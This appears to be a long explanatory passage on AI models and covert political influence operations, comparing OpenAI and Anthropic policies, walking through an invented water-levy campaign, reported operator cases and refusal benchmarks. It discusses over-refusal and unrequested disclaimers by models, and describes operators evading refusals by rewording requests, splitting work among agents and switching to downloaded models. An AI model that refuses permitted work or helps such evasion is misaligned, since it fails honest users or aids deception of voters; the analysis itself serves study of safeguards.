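OpenAI's volume rule would have been a poor fit for this case because a broadcast attacking France might name no candidate, party or ballot measure, and OpenAI permits help with scripts that a person will deliver. The strongest reasons to refuse, which would have applied even to a single broadcast, were that the operator was disguising Russian material as local journalism and forging government documents.

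### Where a limit on volume might help

The evidence supports OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots more than its ban on bulk emails. In the *Science* study, conversations were substantially more persuasive than written messages on the same subject. A chatbot can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which no team of canvassers can do. Anthropic's requirement that chatbots identify themselves is useful to voters, but it might not make the chatbots much less persuasive, because labels on AI-written policy arguments made little difference in the experiment described earlier.

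That doesn't prove an honest campaign chatbot would harm voters. Some would learn about a candidate's policies from it, and campaigns are supposed to change people's minds with accurate arguments. Accuracy is the stronger concern, because the chatbot's replies may reach voters before anyone in the campaign has read them. An AI company could reasonably keep restricting such chatbots while researchers test them in real elections, provided it says what results would lead it to lift the restriction.

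Bulk writing that a person checks is much easier to defend. If the council candidate asks for a newsletter to 8,000 homes, she can read it once, correct the mistakes and put her name on it, and her opponents can read it too.

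## What a model can tell from a request

Meta's investigators can see when forty accounts log in from the same office. A model asked to write forty comments can't see which accounts will post them. It has only the request, the earlier conversation and any attached files. An AI company that wants to apply the platforms' rule has to decide which of these it can use as evidence in place of login records.

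### From login records to instructions

The table splits coordinated inauthentic behaviour into four elements. Meta has dropped the last one, a strategic goal, from its definition, but users sometimes tell a model their goal.

| Element | What a platform sees | What a model sees | What the AI company sees across accounts | What none of them sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Shared devices and hosting, posts within minutes of each other | The batch size, a posting timetable, a request to vary one message | The same template in many conversations, or several accounts taking turns | Instructions that people give by phone or in person |
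| Fake accounts | Creation dates, empty profiles, AI-generated photographs | Requests for names, biographies and different voices, or for software that makes new accounts look used | The same personas turning up in different accounts | Whether a real person agreed to lend her name |
| Misleading people about identity | A "local" page that somebody runs from abroad | Instructions to leave out the sponsor, sound like a resident or hide a foreign accent in the writing | Signs of the user's location, and a different story in another conversation | Who is paying, if the money moves elsewhere |
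| Strategic goal | Topics, targets and timing, such as a burst of posts before a vote | The stated purpose and earlier turns | Plans and progress reports for a client or superior | What the client privately wants |

Most of a model's clues are weaker evidence than a platform's login records. Shared logins are good evidence that one person controls two accounts, whereas a request for forty comments could be for a novel or a training course for moderators. But a user may tell the model what they intend, which a platform has to infer. A platform's records contain nothing like an instruction to make forty comments "sound like different people".

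Earlier turns can change what a request means. A request for a dozen short opinions about water bills reveals little about its purpose. If the user asked ten minutes earlier how to stop a platform from linking their accounts, the opinions are probably for those accounts. However, a model doesn't always have the earlier turns. A user can start a new conversation, and OpenAI notes in its Model Spec that the beginning of a very long conversation may be cut off.

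The model has even less information when a developer has built it into other software. According to OpenAI, it then can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its text relates to what that person sees. LKM, the French agency, sent Claude requests of this kind, specifying a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Any online newspaper might give the same formatting instructions, so they don't show that the articles went to 70 fake newsrooms.

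The company can compare conversations that the model handles separately. Anthropic uses automated classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, to help enforce its election rules. The people behind the MEK-aligned operation didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but Anthropic found the same playbook in all their workspaces. A platform that relied on shared logins to link accounts could have missed that connection.

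### Fifty tweets from Kenya

The Kenyan operator's requests show which clues matter. The operator asked for exactly 50 spontaneous-looking tweets at a time and supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Some batches were already drafted, and Claude's job was to make them sound more human. In some sessions, Claude put the finished posts in a small interactive panel that let the operator copy them all at once.

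Besides praising the energy minister, the posts claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 general election.

The request for 50 posts is weak evidence of a covert operation by itself, since a shop might write 50 posts at once and publish one a day. Character limits are normal on social media, and many people ask a model to make stiff writing sound natural. The instruction to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment is stronger evidence, because the operator had planned them. Given that instruction, the number matters too, since 50 supposedly spontaneous posts imitate a crowd.

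Claude couldn't see who would publish the posts. Anthropic says the activity stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, and that Kenyan agencies commonly pay influencers to push a narrative. Claude would not have needed to know whether a fake account or an influencer would post a given tweet, because readers would have mistaken a planned campaign for public opinion either way.

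The operator reused the template for retail brands under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". In one job, the operator turned a promotional message into tweets written to look ordinary, with a link in every fifth one. The other four were presumably meant to make the fifth look like a friend's recommendation.

This operator seems to have treated a minister and a shop as much the same kind of client. Both sets of posts gave a false impression of how many people independently liked something. A shopper usually has less at stake than a voter, but a model that helped with the retail posts would have given the operator a template to reuse for politics. One case can't show how many agencies work this way, although Anthropic considers it part of a common pattern in Kenya.

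The new section of Anthropic's policy covers both kinds of client. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited such activity, but in rules scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The policy now prohibits fake personas and accounts that mislead people about, among other things, "how widely a view is held", and gives fake reviews as an example. On a close reading, the Kenyan fake accounts would fall under that clause, and the paid influencers, who were real people, would fall under a separate clause on hidden sponsorship.

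OpenAI's help page on campaigning also prohibits astroturfing, but the page is about candidates, parties and ballot measures, so a shop's invented customers would have to fall under OpenAI's other rules. OpenAI evidently had grounds to act against the Kenyan activity, because it gave Anthropic the tip that started the investigation. The tip concerned "recidivist activity", which suggests that someone OpenAI had already dealt with had come back. So OpenAI's enforcement had not ended the work, and finding the Claude account took information from both companies.

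### Eight requests from a water campaign

In this invented example, voters in the town of Millbrook will soon decide on a levy, a local tax to pay for new water pipes. Millbrook Clean Water, a genuine residents' group, supports the levy, and its facts about the pipes are correct. One of its volunteers makes eight requests to a model.

The table compares the requests with the five tests of source, coordination, personas, content and targeting, and with the two companies' current policies.

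| Request | Tests that give a reason to refuse | OpenAI | Anthropic | Missing fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the group's chair | None | Allowed | Not prohibited | None |
| 50 versions of a signed advertisement | None, or targeting if each is for a different audience | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Why the group wants 50 |
| 50 comments "from different residents" | Source, coordination, personas and content | Prohibited | Prohibited | Whether the residents exist |
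| A letter template for real members | None, if the letter is true of whoever signs it | Unclear, and probably prohibited in bulk | Not prohibited | What each member has experienced |
| An opinion piece for a consenting doctor to sign | Source, if it hides an interest | Probably allowed | Not prohibited, unless it hides a sponsor | The doctor's ties to the group |
| A choice of message for each voter | Targeting | Prohibited | Depends on the data and the messages | Where the data came from |
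| Scripts for paid creators who will not disclose payment | Source | Probably prohibited | Prohibited | None |
| Scheduling software for many accounts | Source, coordination and personas, if the accounts are fake | Prohibited for campaign messages | Depends on the accounts | Who owns the accounts |

The speech is an easy case because the chair will deliver it in person and answer for it. A model can help with it as it would with a wedding toast.

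The comments are also easy to judge. The volunteer has given no residents' names or words and wants the model to supply the differences between the comments. A line like "I've lived on Mill Road for thirty years" would be false even though the pipes do leak. If 50 people had spoken at a public meeting and the volunteer had notes of what each one said, a model could tidy up those remarks for each speaker to approve. But a volunteer with such notes would probably have attached them.

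Campaigns often test several headlines for an advertisement to see which gets the best response, and every version here carries the group's name. But OpenAI's definition of campaigning includes ballot measures such as the levy. It also covers generating advertisements at scale, even if a person places them. If the group says it wants to look at 50 versions and print one, the request resembles brainstorming slogans, which OpenAI permits if a person will deliver them. OpenAI's help page doesn't settle that case. Anthropic has no comparable rule. The companies disagree about volume itself, so more information about the group would not resolve the difference.

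Asking members to write to the council is ordinary organising. OpenAI prohibits "fake voter letters", which suggests that it sees real voters' letters differently, but it also prohibits creating campaign emails. It is therefore unclear whether its rules allow a template letter that a thousand members will email.

The template could also mislead people by accident. "My tap water has been brown since March" may be true of the member who suggested it but false of most people who sign. The model can avoid this without checking anyone's water by leaving a gap where each member describes any trouble she has had, and writing the rest of the letter about the pipes.

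**The doctor's article.** The doctor agrees with the levy and consents to sign the article. If she reads the draft, checks the medical claims and changes anything she wouldn't say herself, the group is acting much like a speechwriter. Readers might judge the article differently if they knew the group was paying her or that she was its treasurer. The model can ask about such ties and disclose them in a line at the end, such as "Dr Shah is a member of Millbrook Clean Water."

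It is less clear whether the article should mention that the group wrote the first draft. Anthropic prohibits hiding the sponsorship of messages meant to influence the public, but an unpaid draft may not count as sponsorship. Anthropic also forbids submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", so the local newspaper's AI policy could matter as much as the group's arrangement with the doctor.

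OpenAI's help page explicitly prohibits choosing a message for each voter. By contrast, Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic removed its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, while still prohibiting deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data. The old ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or notifying voters of ballot problems they can still fix, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026).

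Sending a Spanish leaflet to the Millbrook households that asked for one tailors a message to particular voters, but it is hard to object to. If the volunteer uploads a list of people who are behind on their water bills and asks which of them to frighten, the model should refuse. In less obvious cases, the source of the list matters most, because people who signed up at the group's stall expected to hear from it and people on a list from the water company did not.

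**The paid creators.** The scripts are true, the creators are real and each will post from her own account, so only the source test, of the five, gives a reason to refuse. Anthropic's clause on hidden sponsorship explicitly covers the scripts. OpenAI's page is less direct. It allows scripts that a person will deliver but prohibits astroturfing, which seems to include paid praise presented as a creator's own opinion.

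The model can detect the hidden payment only because the volunteer mentioned it. A rule that depends on what users disclose catches careless and candid people more often than experienced operators, who disclose less.

Organisations use scheduling software every day to publish from their own pages. A model can learn a lot from the features a user requests. The platform aimed at Malaysia regularly renewed its fake accounts' cookies and IP addresses, which social media companies can use to recognise a visitor. Its dashboard also let users set the number of artificial views for each target. Millbrook Clean Water needs neither feature to post a newsletter on its own pages.

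But suppose 200 members hand over their passwords so the group can post for them. The accounts belong to real people who support the levy, but their friends would be reading posts that the members may never have seen. If the software shows each member a draft and waits for her approval, it works much like the letter template. Without that step, the group would be posting its own messages under 200 other people's names.

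OpenAI would prohibit even the version with approvals, because it doesn't allow anyone to connect campaign messages to third-party distribution tools. Anthropic prohibits tools designed for deceptive campaigns, which doesn't rule out a scheduler designed for an honest campaign.

The order of the requests also matters. Once the volunteer has asked for comments from 50 invented residents, software for running many accounts looks like a way to post them, and the model should refuse to build it unless she can explain what has changed. It could still write the chair's speech, because the speech deceives nobody and the group could deliver it honestly whatever the volunteer had planned for the comments.

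### Whether to help, ask or refuse

A model that isn't sure about a request can write the text, ask who will publish it, offer a version that discloses the source, or refuse. How readily it should refuse depends partly on how many of the people asking are dishonest.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one recent week. About 0.51% of American conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke its election rules.

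A model that refuses 99% of rule-breaking requests and only 1% of legitimate ones could still be wrong in most of its refusals. If all the rule-breaking conversations are among the 5,100 on elections, the model would refuse about 20 rule-breaking conversations and 51 legitimate ones, so roughly seven in ten refusals would be mistakes.

The real proportion of rule-breakers is uncertain. If the 0.002% applies to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. It also counts only violations the analysis recognised, so it would miss an operator's innocent-looking requests. The figures for politics and elections describe the consumer app, but the Bangladeshi operator used a program connected directly to Claude. Counting conversations can also understate the harm one persistent operator does. Even so, a political subject and a large batch would not be enough to justify a refusal.

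An honest user can answer a clarifying question in a few seconds. "Who will publish these, and under what name?" would settle the scheduling software case, and "Do you have any connection with the group?" would help with the doctor's article. OpenAI recommends clarifying questions in its Model Spec where a model might otherwise misunderstand what the user wants. Here they would also be used to check for deception, which is harder because a dishonest user can invent an answer, as the Zurich researchers did about consent.

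Asking a question can be useful even when the user might lie. Some people will not have thought about disclosure until the model mentions it. Others will give an answer that the company can later compare with what they said in another conversation. But the model should ask only if the answer could change what it does. For example, questioning the volunteer who will deliver the chair's speech would waste her time.

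A disclosed version suits the paid creators. The model could open each script with "Millbrook Clean Water is paying me to make this video" and explain that it can't help hide the payment. A creator could easily delete that sentence, so the offer does little against someone determined to deceive, but an honest campaign could use the scripts straight away.

Disclosure doesn't make the 50 comments acceptable in the same way. If the model wrote them and added a reminder to say who had produced them, the volunteer could ignore the reminder and still have exactly what she asked for. A better offer is a single post from the group about why it supports the levy, or a short form for collecting real residents' views.

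Refusal makes sense when the user has described the deception and the work would be of little use without it. The model should keep refusing if only the wording changes, as with the milder language that the operator of the Malaysian platform negotiated. If the volunteer asks for invented residents and then for "50 diverse sample perspectives", the model should assume that she wants the same thing until she gives a different use for them.

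A model may also refuse an obvious request but help with a less obvious part of the same deception. Anthropic describes a China-based operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Claude declined several requests, including some for large numbers of fake personas. But the operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked deceptive messages for dialect and military vocabulary. Such a check is harder to recognise as part of a deception than a request for many fake personas, because it looks like ordinary language help unless the model considers whom the message is meant to fool.

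Anthropic has more options than the model. It says it may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It also says that a blocked answer doesn't by itself show that the user broke the policy. The volunteer's first bad request might therefore lead only to a refusal, while the same request from ten linked accounts could lead to a ban.

### When an agent also publishes

An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by opening a browser, running programs or sending messages. If Millbrook Clean Water asks an ordinary chatbot for a post, a person still has to copy it and decide where to put it. An agent asked to write and publish the post may do so without anyone reading it first.

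That makes mistakes more serious. An agent that gets the date of the vote wrong could tell the whole town before the volunteer notices, and deleting the post wouldn't correct the date for everyone who had read it. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email.

Anthropic's rules also apply to agents, and make users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems. *Using agents according to our usage policy* lists prohibited uses, including automating coordinated inauthentic behaviour, manipulating online polls, producing artificial likes or comments, and running multiple accounts to evade detection. Most of these are actions, so a rule that covers only text could miss them, for example when an agent clicks "like" 500 times without writing anything.

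Anthropic's requirements have become looser in one respect. Its previous policy treated automatically generating and publishing media content as a high-risk use, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. For high-risk uses, a qualified professional had to review advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected people. The new list of 11 high-risk areas doesn't include publishing, and Anthropic didn't explain why in its announcement. The rules against false and deceptive content still apply, but they don't require anyone to read a post before an agent publishes it.

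The EU's AI Act gives publishers a reason to keep a person involved, because it makes an exception to its labelling rule for text that a human has reviewed. A campaign in the EU could not use that exception if its AI agent published posts that nobody had read.

Publishing can also give a model information that it lacks when it only writes. Suppose the volunteer asks an agent to post the newsletter. If the browser opens on the group's official page, the agent can go ahead. If the browser is signed in as "Linda, proud grandmother", the agent should stop and ask who Linda is and whether she has agreed to the post.

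The agent's standing instructions may be just as revealing. In the MEK-aligned operation, the agents' memory files contained banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. The operation's first Instagram posts left out the Mojahedin's name to look like neutral news. A request for one of these posts would seem harmless, but an agent that had read the files would have good reason to refuse it.

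An operator can avoid this by dividing the work, as the one in Bangladesh did. An agent whose only job was to schedule the videos would have seen a folder of finished files and a timetable. It could still check the channel's name and the videos themselves, but it wouldn't have seen the operator describe the material as fake news.

A simple compromise for most small campaigns is for the agent to write the posts, put them in order and load them into the group's own page, then leave the volunteer to read and publish them.

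## How well models apply these rules

A policy that permits the Millbrook chair's speech and prohibits the 50 invented residents is useful only if the model treats the two requests differently. Companies and independent researchers have tested whether models make such distinctions. Models do very well on some tests and badly on others, partly because the tests differ in what counts as a mistake.

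### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports three tests from April. In the simplest, the company gave its models the 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests mentioned earlier, all based on how people talk to Claude about elections. The harmful ones included attempts to obtain election misinformation. A response counted as appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

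A combined score like this doesn't show which kind of mistake a model made. A model that scored 95% might have helped with 30 harmful requests, turned away 30 honest users, or done some of both. The distinction hardly matters for Sonnet 4.6, which scored 99.8% and so made about one mistake in 600.

In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reported separately how often the model responded harmfully to harmful requests and how often it refused legitimate ones. Opus 5 declined every harmful request. It refused 0.17% of the legitimate requests when tested without the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its own app, and none when tested with them. Claude Fable 5 refused no legitimate requests, but it responded harmfully to 0.67% of the harmful ones when tested without those instructions.

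These are excellent results, but 300 legitimate requests are too few to rule out a low refusal rate. If a model refused 1% of legitimate requests, a random sample of 300 would contain no refusals about one time in 20. Anthropic also wrote the requests and graded the answers, so it had already decided which requests were harmful. The doctor's article for the Millbrook campaign would be hard to classify as either harmful or legitimate.

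The second April test used simulated conversations in which a user worked towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The July system card added a separate set of conversations about elections, in which the simulated user gradually asks for more. The set covers 12 scenarios, including writing code to clone an elected official's voice and packaging fabricated claims as viral posts. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times with different users and conversation lengths. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations and failed in about 11. The ten versions of each scenario are probably quite similar, so the result depends heavily on which 12 scenarios Anthropic chose.

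Anthropic also describes a request for tweets in which a set of fictional personas react to a debate. Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing. Anthropic presents this as progress in recognising that a harmless-looking request can serve a harmful purpose. But a teacher preparing a lesson on online propaganda might make the same request, and Opus 5 would have done better to ask where the tweets would appear.

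The third test examined whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign without a person prompting each step. With their usual training and safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested them without safeguards to measure what they could do when they didn't refuse. Under those conditions, only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, explains that the score was the average share of 70 success criteria the model met in each scenario. A model could therefore meet half of the criteria without being able to run a working operation.

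Anthropic made this test harder in July. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses for its fake accounts, and the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit posting. In some runs, the operator changes the campaign's goal halfway through. The normal version of Opus 5 refused, and a version without the training to refuse was still far from able to run an operation alone.

The refusals are only partly reassuring, because the model was told to run a campaign that plainly broke the rules, whereas the operators described earlier often asked for smaller tasks, such as writing tweets or translating text.

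### What independent researchers found

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models. Each week, the benchmark takes 50 claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, choosing ones that would do serious harm if many people wrongly believed them. Its scoring leaves out claims that a fact-checking model has rated true. It asks each model to write a social media post promoting the claim, using four prompts that range from a bare request to one casting the model as a news influencer or campaigner. The prompts don't mention propaganda or the claim's source.

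Another AI model then judges whether the response repeats the claim at full strength, makes it worse, weakens it or leaves it out. On the main measure, its judgments matched those of human reviewers 92.3% of the time.

A model can do well on this test by avoiding politics altogether. To check for that, the researchers also asked the models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented criticisms of China. The table shows how often seven of the models stated each kind of claim at full strength or stronger.

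| Model | State-media claims | Uncontroversial facts | Documented criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The Claude models promoted the fewest state-media claims but were also the most reluctant to state plain facts. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 refused almost no legitimate requests. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers counted more than refusals. For example, Haiku 4.5 often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge treated as weakening the claim. Such advice makes a model less useful to a press officer, who has to delete it from her posts, even if the model never refuses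 her requests.

Two of the Chinese models had a different problem, often producing no post when asked to criticize China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the uncontroversial facts but only 18% of the criticisms of China. Kimi K3 showed a similar gap, partly because its developer's online service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. Kimi's apparently good performance on propaganda may therefore partly reflect censorship.

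GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time. It never made a claim worse, and in 35% of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful. The three Ministral models made claims worse in more than 60% of their responses, inventing details.

All the prompts were in English, and the models could not search the web to check new claims. The test also measures whether models follow a rule against false content more than whether they follow one against hidden sources. Someone who read the claim online and sincerely believed it might ask for the same post, and a model with no information that a state is behind the request can't refuse for that reason.

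An older study shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a failure. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 2,200 prompts for an imagined British operation. The prompts asked for news articles, social media biographies, posts and replies. They covered false voting information and invented claims about 50 members of parliament. Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts on either subject.

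These models date from 2019 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Many of the prompts also look harmless, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. One type is a request for the Twitter biography of a left-wing resident of a particular town, and another is for the start of an article about an MP approving a nuclear power station. Neither reveals the operation, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

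Williams and colleagues also asked the models 50 ordinary questions about elections, and conclude that models which refused the harmful prompts tended to refuse ordinary ones too. But in their detailed results, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused some harmful prompts and none of the ordinary questions. A model can therefore refuse some harmful requests without over-refusing ordinary ones, although 50 questions are a small test.

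In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether models follow their own developers' published rules. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each rule, kept 20 per rule, and used AI models to judge the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Model Spec 79% of the time on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation.

That result is concerning, but it could partly reflect how the judges read the rule. Under another rule, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's text called for only generic safety advice. The rule on political manipulation could cause similar disputes because the term "broad audience" is unclear. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old. A more recent study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), reports that ChatGPT complied with 44.4% of requests involving disinformation and censorship, but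 the study used only 18 prompts.

### Does a model refuse both sides equally?

A model can apply a neutral rule unevenly. In the British study, the three models that refused most often were much more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse to write invented claims about women than about men, and about Labour MPs than about Conservative ones.

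*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026) found another inconsistency in models from around the 2024 US election. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give percentages for Kamala Harris but gave them for Donald Trump. The study suggests, but did not test, that companies' safeguards against election misinformation caused such refusals.

Anthropic checks for uneven treatment with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing political positions. Another Claude model grades whether both sides receive answers of similar depth and quality. In April, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The July system card reports that Opus 4.8 was more likely than Opus 5 to write a fuller persuasive essay for one side or add disclaimers to only one of them. One of two rival campaigns could therefore get an essay that needs more editing than the other's.

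A Claude grader may share the biases of the Claude model it grades, so outside tests matter here too. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections and found party-specific patterns in their performance.

Other tests measure how accurately chatbots answer questions. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' answers about elections failed Forum AI's assessment 90% of the time. Forum AI failed answers for inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

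Neither result shows whether a chatbot would write propaganda when asked, because a model may recognise a false claim and still promote it. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned the claim in 62.5% of its responses but produced a post every time.

### A million political requests

The earlier calculation with Anthropic's figures assumed that a model wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests. A much lower rate can still affect many people. Suppose a model receives one million political requests, each from a different person, and one in a thousand comes from a covert operator. If the model refuses 0.2% of the 999,000 honest requests, it turns away 1,998 honest users. Even if it also refused all 1,000 covert requests, about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

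The result depends on the assumed rate of mistaken refusals and the assumed share of covert requests. If the model refused 1% of honest requests, a rate that a test with 300 prompts could miss, it would refuse 9,990 of them. If one request in a hundred were covert, there would be 10,000 covert requests and, at the 0.2% rate, only 1,980 mistaken refusals. A company therefore can't tell whether its error rate is acceptable without some idea of how common covert use is.

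The available evidence suggests abuse is rare. Besides the 2026 figures discussed earlier, Anthropic reported low levels of abuse around the 2024 US election. During election week, users asked Claude for analysis in about two-thirds of election-related conversations.

The numbers also give every mistake the same weight, even though some do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing an honest user may waste a few minutes of their time, while helping a covert operator may produce 50 comments that mislead thousands of readers. This difference can justify some mistaken refusals when a request looks like serious deception.

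### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what happened after ChatGPT refused to help the user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The user made the request in mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

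The proposed campaign had six parts. The operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings and use fake accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living. They would also pose as foreign residents and email complaints to Japanese politicians. The other two parts were attacking American tariffs and spreading positive comments about Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

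At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The report listed hashtags, and OpenAI found one of them on several websites alongside memes attacking Takaichi.

The campaign seems to have achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found each had fewer than ten views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI may have found only part of the campaign, and nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's advice would have made it more effective.

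ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign went ahead. When a model refuses a request, people often rephrase it or go elsewhere.

The status reports are a harder case. The user periodically had ChatGPT edit them, which is usually ordinary office work. But these reports described covert operations, including forged documents and harassment of dissidents, so ChatGPT had good reason to refuse these requests too. The reports also gave OpenAI's investigators much of their evidence, but that doesn't justify editing them, because the investigators could have read the user's requests even if ChatGPT had refused.

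### Looking at accounts instead of single requests

An investigator can look for a pattern across an account's history, which greatly reduces the problem of wrongly flagging honest users when offenders are rare. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a classifier flags 0.2% of honest requests and half of covert ones, and that a person reviews any account with at least three flags in ten requests. If each flag were independent, only about one in a million honest accounts would be reviewed, compared with about 95% of covert accounts.

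In practice, flags are not independent. A novelist writing about a troll farm might trigger the classifier every day. Many more honest accounts would so reach the threshold than calculated, which is a good reason for a person to examine an account before the company bans it. A mistaken ban also does more damage than a mistaken refusal, because the user loses access for all her other work.

Some patterns appear only when a company connects several accounts. The Bangladeshi operator's 29 Claude accounts averaged three or four batches of fake news each, so one account would usually have shown a small fraction of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and, because it expects the operator to open new ones, also built detection methods based on how the operation worked.

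Users may also reveal who they are over time. The people at the three Iranian institutions hid their locations, but in conversation they repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and the official branding on the users' documents.

Investigators can also search for the finished text online. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. Their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, which OpenAI thinks was mainly because of the accounts' follower counts. ChatGPT could not have inferred from the prompt alone that six accounts would post the tweets.

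Anthropic found most of the cases in its September report itself. It says it found the Malaysian platform and the Russian state-media accounts through internal detection, and the Iranian, Bangladeshi and French cases through its own investigations. The case of the Kenyan operator was an exception and came from an OpenAI tip.

Companies also share what they find, such as website addresses and account names. Earlier work by OpenAI and Meta helped with the Chinese case. The user's activity led OpenAI to a website that it had publicly linked to the Spamouflage network in 2024. Meta had already attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

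Like Meta's takedown reports, the AI companies' reports describe only operations that somebody caught, so they can't show what share of covert use the investigations stop.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these investigations can cover people who run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. If the developer later improves the model's refusals, they can keep using the old copy.

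The Chinese operation already used locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, according to its status reports. Williams and colleagues ran several of the models in their study locally and noted that many disinformation operations might prefer to do the same.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, but the filters on the developer's online service don't come with the download. For example, someone running Kimi K3 privately would avoid the filter that blocked prompts about China. Several downloadable models also rarely refused. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick repeated or worsened 66.5% of the state-media claims, and Google's Gemma 4 31B did so for 78.3%.

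A covert operator who is refused a routine translation can get it from a downloaded model, while an honest user who relies on ChatGPT or Claude has to find another tool. This weakens the case for refusing ordinary requests just because a covert operator might make them. The companies' rules still have some use. The Chinese operation had its own models, but one of its members brought the Takaichi plan to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI the chance to refuse it and investigate.
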